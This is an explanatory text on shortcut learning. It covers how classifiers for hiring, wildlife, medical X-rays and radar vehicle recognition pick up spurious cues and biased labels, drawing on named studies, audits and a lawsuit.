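D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the initial parameters and other random choices. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

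The models also varied on data that had not been artificially damaged. The researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. The versions differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. In a language task, 100 versions of a model identified whom a pronoun referred to, and all were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. But on sentences designed to expose reliance on gender stereotypes, the correlation between each model's preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

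These results limit what simplicity bias can explain. If one cue were always the easiest, every run should have relied on it to the same degree. Training probably picks the easiest cue consistently when it is much easier than the others, as the digits were in Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures, and depends more on chance when several cues are about equally easy. The result of a shifted test therefore applies to the particular model tested. If developers retrain that model with the same data and code but a new seed, its held-out score may hardly change while its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs does, so they would have to run the shifted test again.

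## Hiring tools that learned the wrong signals

The best-known hiring tool to learn the wrong signals is one that Amazon began building in 2014 to score job applications. The public account comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Amazon declined to discuss the technology's problems, so the details below depend on what those sources said.

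### Amazon's résumé scores

Amazon's team in Edinburgh grew to around a dozen people. They wanted a program that could take 100 résumés and return the best five. They built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

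By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores of applicants for software development and other technical jobs depended on gender. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. One source said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as writing computer code. Even an essential skill doesn't help a model distinguish between candidates if nearly all of them list it.

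The shortage of women in the data does not explain the penalty by itself. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied, and 100 of the women's résumés contained the word "women's". If the company had hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women, about 10 of those 100 applicants would have been hired. The word would not have helped predict who was hired, so a model trained to predict hiring would not learn to penalise it. If the company had hired only 5% of the women, applicants with the word would have been hired at about half the men's rate, and the model would learn to penalise it. A model could also score résumés by how closely they resemble those of past recruits, in which case an unusual word might lower the score whatever the hiring rates were. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman favours an explanation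 of this kind. She writes that a tool which looks for résumés like those in its training set is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin's report does not specify what the models were trained to predict, so it does not show which explanation is right.

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. According to the sources, this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Executives eventually lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Gender bias was only one reason. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random.

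The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on its rankings alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. The case is therefore good evidence of what a model can learn from old résumés, but much weaker evidence that anyone missed out on a job because of the tool.

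### Why deleting a word leaves substitutes

A proxy is a cue that carries information about a property the model does not receive directly, such as gender. The names of the two women's colleges and the verbs were all proxies. A single verb reveals little, but a model can combine many. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and each of three phrases appears on 20% of men's résumés and 10% of women's, independently of the others. One of these phrases raises the odds that the applicant is a man from even to 2 to 1. All three raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, although none of them mentions gender. The 50,000 terms may include hundreds of such proxies.

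A model retrained without the most obvious proxy, such as the word "women's", may give more weight to the proxies that remain. When a strong cue is present, it can limit how much the model learns from weaker ones, an effect called gradient starvation.

Substitutes for a deleted word matter most when the labels depend on gender. If the company had hired equally qualified men and women at equal rates, and "women's" had happened to appear on weaker applications, deleting the word would probably have been enough, because the model would have had no gender difference in hiring to learn from college names or verbs.

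In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) object more broadly to vendors' claims to remove gender and race from their systems. They argue that developers cannot isolate and remove these attributes, because gender and race shape how people speak and present themselves, and how employers judge them. Their evidence comes from the marketing material of hiring-software companies, and they did not test any of the products.

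### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

In February 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published a test of hiring software from Retorio, a Munich start-up. The software analysed video interviews and scored applicants on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the journalists produced several hundred clips in two ways. An actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits, and video producers digitally altered recordings of a diverse group of people. Each comparison changed only one factor, so a difference in score could not come from what the applicant had said.

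The scores sometimes changed considerably. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that the software rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. Darkening the video of a Black woman lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. An Asian test subject scored much higher on conscientiousness and much lower on neuroticism with art or a bookshelf behind him than in front of a plain wall. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the company said the software also analysed speech.

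Retorio replied that its assessment takes such factors into account, as a normal job interview does. Co-founder Christoph Hohenberger later told MIT Technology Review (*We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*) that he did not know the details of the test. He added that the software was an aid for human recruiters and "not an automatic filter".

The way Retorio trained its model helps explain its first reply. The company said it had used videos of more than 12,000 people, and that about 2,500 others had rated how those people came across. In a white paper, it also describes its technology as combining peer ratings with the Big Five. The training labels therefore recorded other people's impressions of a speaker rather than the speaker's actual conscientiousness. The company reported that the software agreed with a group of human observers 90% of the time. If bookshelves impressed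 those observers, a model that rewards bookshelves would agree with them more often.

Retorio tried to prevent discrimination by comparing the average scores of different groups, such as men and women, and adjusting them if they differed. This check cannot detect the effect of a bookshelf in the background if bookshelves are equally common behind men and women, because they raise both averages by the same amount, even though applicants without one still score lower than they would with one.

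MIT Technology Review's reporters tried a cruder experiment on two other interview tools. One of them applied for an invented office job and answered every question by reading aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics. Curious Thing had scored her English at 8.5 out of 9 in a normal interview, and it gave her 6 out of 9 both times she answered in German. MyInterview rated her a 73% match for the job, although its automatic transcript of her answers was gibberish. A psychologist working with the company said the software had inferred her personality from her voice. The reporters describe the German trial for only one applicant, so it is little evidence of how accurate the tools are on ordinary interviews, but it shows that an applicant could get a respectable score without giving any relevant answers.

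### The name Jared and high-school lacrosse

A standard anecdote about résumé screeners comes from a 2018 Quartz article. Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer, said that a client had audited a screening tool it was considering. The audit found that the two factors most indicative of good job performance were the name Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Girouard said the client decided not to use the tool.

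Later accounts sound more confident but add no evidence. OnLabor's *What's the deal with algorithmic discrimination?* calls the tool notorious, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023) opens by imagining a workplace full of Jareds. Neither identifies the vendor, the employer or the data. The only evidence for the case is one lawyer's description of an unpublished audit.

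The story is still plausible, because a rare name can match the labels by chance in a small staff, just as an irrelevant property can in a small set of pictures. Suppose a company rates 20 of its 200 employees as excellent, and 1,000 names and other terms each appear on exactly three of the employees' résumés. By chance, about one of these terms will appear only on the résumés of excellent employees. A model that weighs terms by how well they predict performance will rank that term near the top.

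The link with lacrosse could have a different explanation. In the United States, the sport has long been associated with wealthy schools, and OnLabor interprets the result as a preference for affluent applicants. If supervisors gave better reviews to people from backgrounds like their own, lacrosse players would have received higher ratings for the same work. The link would then come from bias in the reviews rather than chance, and it would appear again in next year's reviews.

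### A spurious cue or a biased label

The two explanations for Jared and lacrosse correspond to different faults. A spurious cue is something irrelevant that happens to accompany sound labels, while a biased label is a recorded answer that depends on something it shouldn't. A model can reproduce biased labels with perfect accuracy, and the better it learns them, the more faithfully it repeats the bias. OnLabor makes this point about vendors who promise to remove human bias by learning from past decisions, which would work only if those decisions had been unbiased.

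Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a company, and 200 in each group are qualified. The managers invite every qualified man to interview, but only the 100 qualified women whose résumés do not mention a women's organisation. A model trained on these decisions learns the managers' rule exactly.

| Group | Applicants | Invited by managers and model | Model's accuracy against past decisions | Model's accuracy against qualifications |
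|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 200 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Qualified women | 200 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Unqualified men | 300 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified women | 300 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The model matches past decisions perfectly in every group, so even worst-group accuracy does not reveal the fault. A test on shifted data may not reveal it either. The company could try the model on applications from another branch, where far more women apply and the jobs are different. But if the managers there follow the same unwritten rule, the model will again match all their decisions, because the same bias produced the labels in both places.

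If the word "women's" had instead been a spurious cue that happened to appear on weak candidates' résumés, a shifted test would probably have exposed the problem. Some strong candidates at the other branch would have had the word on their résumés, and the model would have wrongly rated them as weak even though fair managers had invited them.

Changing one detail of an application, as Bayerischer Rundfunk did, shows whether the score depends on that detail, and it requires no labels. But someone still has to decide whether the detail should count, which Retorio and its critics disagreed about. The test also doesn't show where the dependence came from. To find out, the journalists could have shown the same pairs of clips to human raters. If the bookshelf had raised the humans' ratings as much as the software's, the fault would have been in the labels; otherwise, the software had probably picked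 up a spurious cue.

Research on automatic personality assessment suggests that the labels were at least part of the problem. Principi, Palmero and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* that such models predict the personality that observers attribute to someone, so the observers' bias enters the training data. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2021) adds that this bias is especially strong in first impressions. Psychologists usually measure a person's own traits with questionnaires, which would give a different label.

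Replacing a biased label is harder than adding examples. An employer could train on job performance instead of invitations, but it knows only how the people it hired performed, and supervisors' reviews may be biased too. In the invented company, the managers never learn how the 100 rejected women would have done.

### Language models as screeners

Many newer tools use a large language model instead of learning from an employer's past decisions. *Is my AI Recruiting biased?*, the abstract of a 2026 PyCon DE talk, describes how the software typically sends the model a job description and a CV and receives a numerical score. Developers train the model on vast amounts of text, then train it further to give acceptable answers. Neither step uses a label such as "hired" that an outsider could inspect, so researchers mostly audit these systems by changing only the name on a résumé.

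The audits have found bias in opposite directions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that turn a text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by their similarity to the job description. They used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. White-associated names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the race comparisons, and female-associated names had one in only 11.1% of the gender comparisons. These percentages measure how often an advantage appeared, not its size.

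An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, asked five chat models to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names. Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men received lower ones. The differences were small, and would have changed an applicant's chances by roughly one to three percentage points if an employer had invited everyone above a fixed score.

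The format of the question also matters. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. All 22 chose the woman more often, in about 57% of cases on average. When the models rated each CV separately, the women's advantage was negligible. Most models also tended to choose the candidate listed first in the prompt, which is a spurious cue.

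*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) suggests that simple audits can miss bias. In simple test scenarios, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The bias also appeared when the model had to infer an applicant's background from cues such as a college affiliation rather than a name. Deleting names would therefore leave other cues to an applicant's background, as deleting "women's" did at Amazon.

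These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wilson and Caliskan measured the similarity of texts, whereas the other three audits asked chat models for a judgement, and developers train chat models not to discriminate. This training may sometimes overcorrect, though none of the audits shows that it caused the preference for women. Developers have since replaced many of the tested models, and newer ones may behave differently.

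In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) examined the effect of writing style in simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who used the screener's own language model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. An audit that changes only the name on a résumé would miss this bias, because both versions have the same style.

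### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of screening software in the United States is a case against Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies that its software discriminates.

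In 2024 a federal court in California accepted that Workday, a software vendor, could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its product. In 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims now in dispute include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to the case. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and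 of other countries.

The June ruling lets the claims go forward without deciding whether they are true. Part of the case rests on disparate impact, a legal doctrine that covers practices that appear neutral but exclude a protected group at a higher rate. Mobley would have to show that the screening had this effect, but he would generally not have to prove what caused it, such as a spurious cue or a biased label.

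## Image classifiers that relied on backgrounds, markings and textures

Many of the best-measured shortcuts come from image recognition, because researchers can separate the parts of a photograph more easily than those of a job application. For example, they can cut out an animal, paste it onto another background and see whether the classifier's output changes. The main studies date from 2018 to 2021 and tested much smaller models than today's.

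### Animals at unfamiliar locations

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. All the pictures from one camera share a background, and each location has its own mix of species. A classifier can therefore learn to predict the species from the background.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested how well an image classifier works at new locations. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a standard network on pictures from ten locations, holding out alternate days for testing. They used nine other locations only for testing and the remaining one to choose the final model.

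The network misclassified 19% of the animals at familiar locations and 41% at new ones. When the researchers trained and tested it on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping roughly halved the gap, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Some of the gap must come from things that cropping leaves in, such as the lighting, the type of camera or the strip of ground around the animal. The experiment did not separate these, so it measures how much the error rate rises at new locations but does not identify the cue responsible.

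Training on all the images from each camera location, rather than a quarter of them, raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimated that 10,000 training examples of a species gave the same error rate at new locations as 500 gave at familiar ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Networks that only had to find an animal, without naming it, were less affected by new locations. Their average precision, a score that penalises both missed animals and false detections, fell from about 77% at familiar locations to 71% at new ones.

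All 20 locations were in one region. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a wildlife model on pictures from this collection and from the African savanna, where the vegetation differs as well.

### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues edited ImageNet pictures to isolate the background. They sorted the pictures into nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and made several versions of each picture.

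One version was a background-only control, in which a strip of the surroundings covered the object. Networks trained on these pictures were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the covered patch, which still showed the object's size. A network trained only on cut-out objects reached 23% on the background-only pictures.

This control shows that backgrounds contain useful information, but an ordinary classifier might not use it. To find out, the researchers pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same category and onto one from a random category. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so any difference in accuracy must come from the background's content. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine categories scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. A ResNet-50 trained on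 all of ImageNet, with its thousand narrower categories, fell from 82.3% to 76.3%. Across all the networks tested, the drop ranged from 6 to 22 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the ImageNet models lost less accuracy. Narrower categories helped slightly, and more training data made almost no difference.

Backgrounds chosen to mislead the classifier caused far more errors than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's category. The most effective insect background made it label up to 52% of other objects as insects. These figures describe a worst case because the researchers searched through many backgrounds to find the most misleading ones.

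The more accurate networks were better at guessing from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. A classifier can therefore use the background as supporting evidence and still rely on the object when the two conflict. People also use backgrounds this way, especially when an object is blurred. A network trained on the original pictures still needed the background to classify about 35% of them correctly, although a person could easily recognise most of the objects.

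### Texture instead of shape

A classifier that ignores the background can still rely on a different feature of the object than its developers expected. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched one of the two objects, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it 22% of the time.

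Ordinary photographs of elephants show both their shape and their skin texture, so preferring texture causes errors only when the texture changes. The researchers repainted ImageNet pictures in the styles of various paintings, which kept the shapes but replaced the textures. The correct category was among the network's top five answers for 93% of ordinary test pictures but only 16% of repainted ones. A network of the same design trained on repainted pictures relied on shape 81% of the time, so the design did not force the original network to prefer texture.

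Texture is less clearly a spurious cue than background is. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so a classifier that uses its texture may be reliable wherever elephants look normal. Texture is more clearly a spurious cue for vehicles, because people can repaint them.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on held-out images from both and on images from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

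The network scored 0.931 on the held-out images and 0.815 in Indiana. It also scored lower on each training hospital separately, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91.5% of all images with pneumonia but only 20.1% of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any lungs, gives an AUC of about

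(1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.86,

and on the actual test set Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 this way.

The hospitals differed partly because most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labelling also differed. At Mount Sinai, an image counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

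To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital, which proved easy. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the source. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

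These results show that a network can recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model did so. To test whether it did, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, held-out images | AUC, Indiana |
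|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the classifier scored on held-out images and the lower it scored on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia, but they fell whichever way the training set was shifted from balance.

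Merging the hospitals' data did not necessarily make the original model worse in new places. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than models trained on Mount Sinai or the NIH alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725. The clearest harm was that the held-out score made the model look much better than it was.

### COVID-19 models and the markings on X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams built COVID-19 detectors by taking all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) recreated this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive examples were 408 X-rays that a public repository had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. Their negative examples came from the NIH's collection of about 112,000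 X-rays.

The resulting networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain's Valencia region. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than a shortcut could explain the loss. Simpler networks also did worse on the Spanish images, as did the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

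To find the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a model's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

The researchers then swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. The experiment used a single pair of images, so it shows that a marker can strongly affect the prediction but not how often this happens.

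Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. In both datasets, patients with COVID-19 tended to be positioned differently from the others, so a model could use their position and still do well on the external test. The researchers concluded that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. X-rays of this condition often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that relies on the tube might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients.

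Later models also used a mixture of cues. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, saliency maps for images from Leeds hospitals highlighted the lower lungs, where signs of the disease appear, but also wires, tubes and written annotations. These maps are weaker evidence than the marker swap because nobody removed the highlighted items to see whether the diagnosis changed.

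### The neural network that learned the weather

The most famous example of an image classifier learning a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual story, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network does very well, but then someone notices that the pictures with tanks were taken in different weather from the pictures without them. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collects several decades of retellings, which disagree on nearly every detail.

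| Year of the version | Pictures | What the network learned | How the failure came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sunny days had tanks, cloudy days had none | New pictures from the same woods |
| 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks in the Gulf War | Publicity photographs or blurry spy photographs | Robot tanks fired at everything or nothing |
| 2008 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Cloudy days had tanks, sunny days had none | Tests by the Pentagon |
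| 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Two rolls of film developed differently | The researchers found out within hours |
| 2012 | A training range with and without tanks | Morning or afternoon shadows | The network found a tank that was completely hidden |

Branwen could not trace any version of the story to a report by people who had done the work. The most likely origin is a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 e-mail, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin told the speaker that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but his e-mail does not mention anyone checking this.

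The speaker may have been presenting work by Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford, who were developing a system to find tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. The dates and subject fit, but the link is a guess. Kanal later wrote that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The project's papers describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so the system probably could not have made the mistake in the story. Branwen concludes that listeners retold Fredkin's question as fact, and that nobody corrected them because the work was secret.

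Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely standardise image brightness and vary it at random during training, and they usually start from a network already trained on a large, varied collection of images. A network that ignored the tank would also fail to locate it, which would alert its developers. Performance on new data usually falls without collapsing. In Torralba and Efros's 2011 tests, for example, a car classifier scored 57% on its own dataset and 36% on another. Branwen considers badly chosen objectives a greater danger than biased datasets, because more data cannot correct them and a more capable system pursues them more effectively.

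The documented cases support part of this argument. None of the models in the hospital, COVID-19 and background studies collapsed completely, and all were research models rather than products that had failed in use, so the studies don't show how often deployed systems fail. Branwen also lists real shortcuts that researchers caught themselves. In one case, students photographed insects in alcohol, one species at a time, and the classifier learned each day's pattern of bubbles.

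The safeguards are less dependable than Branwen suggests. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks were both first trained on ImageNet and still learned shortcuts. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* that marking the object correctly is not enough either. They trained networks to outline and label the birds in the Waterbirds pictures. One network gave 5.7% of the bird pixels the wrong type when the background was unrelated to the type of bird in training, and 12.6% when the background matched the type in 95% of the training pictures. The share of bird pixels it mistook for background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%, so it still found most of each bird but relied more on the background to label it.

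Branwen adds that shortcuts tend to correct themselves, because each error in use supplies a new counterexample for training. This works only if someone discovers the right answer and adds it to the data. A hospital may learn within days that a patient did have pneumonia, but if nobody follows up an error, the model can't be retrained on it.

### Large pretrained and vision-language models

Branwen's strongest argument is that varied data make models rely less on shortcuts, because a shortcut that works for one category will rarely work for a thousand. Models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images are a much harder test of this argument than ImageNet could be. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with text.

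*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a benchmark of photographs showing animals in common and less common surroundings. One CLIP model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but only 71% of those on grass. A classifier that looked only for snow would have missed all the bears on grass, so broad training had taught the model something about the bears themselves. Larger models and better-quality data reduced the drop in accuracy, but more data alone did not reliably help. Ordinary ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had selected backgrounds that caused trouble for a CLIP model.

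Vision-language models answer questions about a picture in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 of them on 124 kinds of spurious cue. The researchers started from questions about real pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, kept the errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain, and generated ten more pictures for each cue. The best model answered only 37.1% of the questions correctly. The benchmark consists of cases chosen for their difficulty, so this score does not mean that such models are wrong about most pictures, but it does show that several models shared weaknesses first found in GPT-4o. Further training on generated examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of cue absent from that training. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the 37.1% does not describe the current ones.

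Researchers were still testing background effects in late 2026. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object. An unfamiliar background could lower accuracy by misleading the model or by depriving it of helpful context. The study therefore includes a target-only control, which places the cut-out object on plain black, plain white or random noise. If a model recognises a boat on plain black but not in a kitchen, the missing water cannot explain the error, because both pictures lack it.

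## Radar and aerial target recognition: how much of the score comes from the target

Hiding the object, or everything except the object, is also a useful control for automatic target recognition software, which identifies military objects in sensor data. Much of the public research uses radar images of stationary vehicles. On the best-known dataset, classifiers identify the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time, but a classifier given only the ground around the vehicle is still correct almost three quarters of the time.

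### Radar images and the two main datasets

A synthetic-aperture radar sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from along its path into one detailed image. It works at night and through cloud. Each pixel's brightness shows how strongly a patch of ground reflected the pulses, so the image has no colour, and a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person cannot tell different targets apart in such images.

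The ground behind the vehicle, which the pulses do not reach, appears as a dark shadow. The shadow's length depends on the vehicle's height and on the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points. Clutter consists of echoes from the surrounding ground, plants and buildings.

Two US defence research organisations, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, released the MSTAR dataset in the 1990s. The public version covers ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, developers train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on 3,203 taken at 15°. The vehicles and scenes are otherwise similar, so the training and test images come from nearly the same distribution. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely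 on MSTAR.

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It contains 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and heavy trucks, and no military ones, so results on it concern how well radar classifiers distinguish vehicles in general. A drone carried the radar over five kinds of scene (city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil) at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. One official test splits the images at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Several others change the scene, angle or radar settings between training and testing.

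### Accuracy with the vehicle removed

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained separate networks on four versions of the images. The first was the whole image. The second covered the vehicle with a black square, leaving only the background, and the third blacked out everything outside that square. The fourth showed only the square's position, without radar data, to test whether the vehicle's location alone revealed its type. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, an image network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

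| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | not tested | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the background-only test on MSTAR, a square covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. Shrinking the square to 64 by 64 pixels raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the useful information is spread through the clutter rather than concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network not pretrained on photographs reached 61.8% from the narrow frame and 80.6% from the whole image.

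A classifier can identify a vehicle in MSTAR from the ground around it because images of one type of vehicle often share the same background, as *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the grass affect its radar echoes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to that of the clutter. The ratio differed between vehicle types but was nearly the same in each type's training and test images. The records that might explain why the backgrounds differ are not public.

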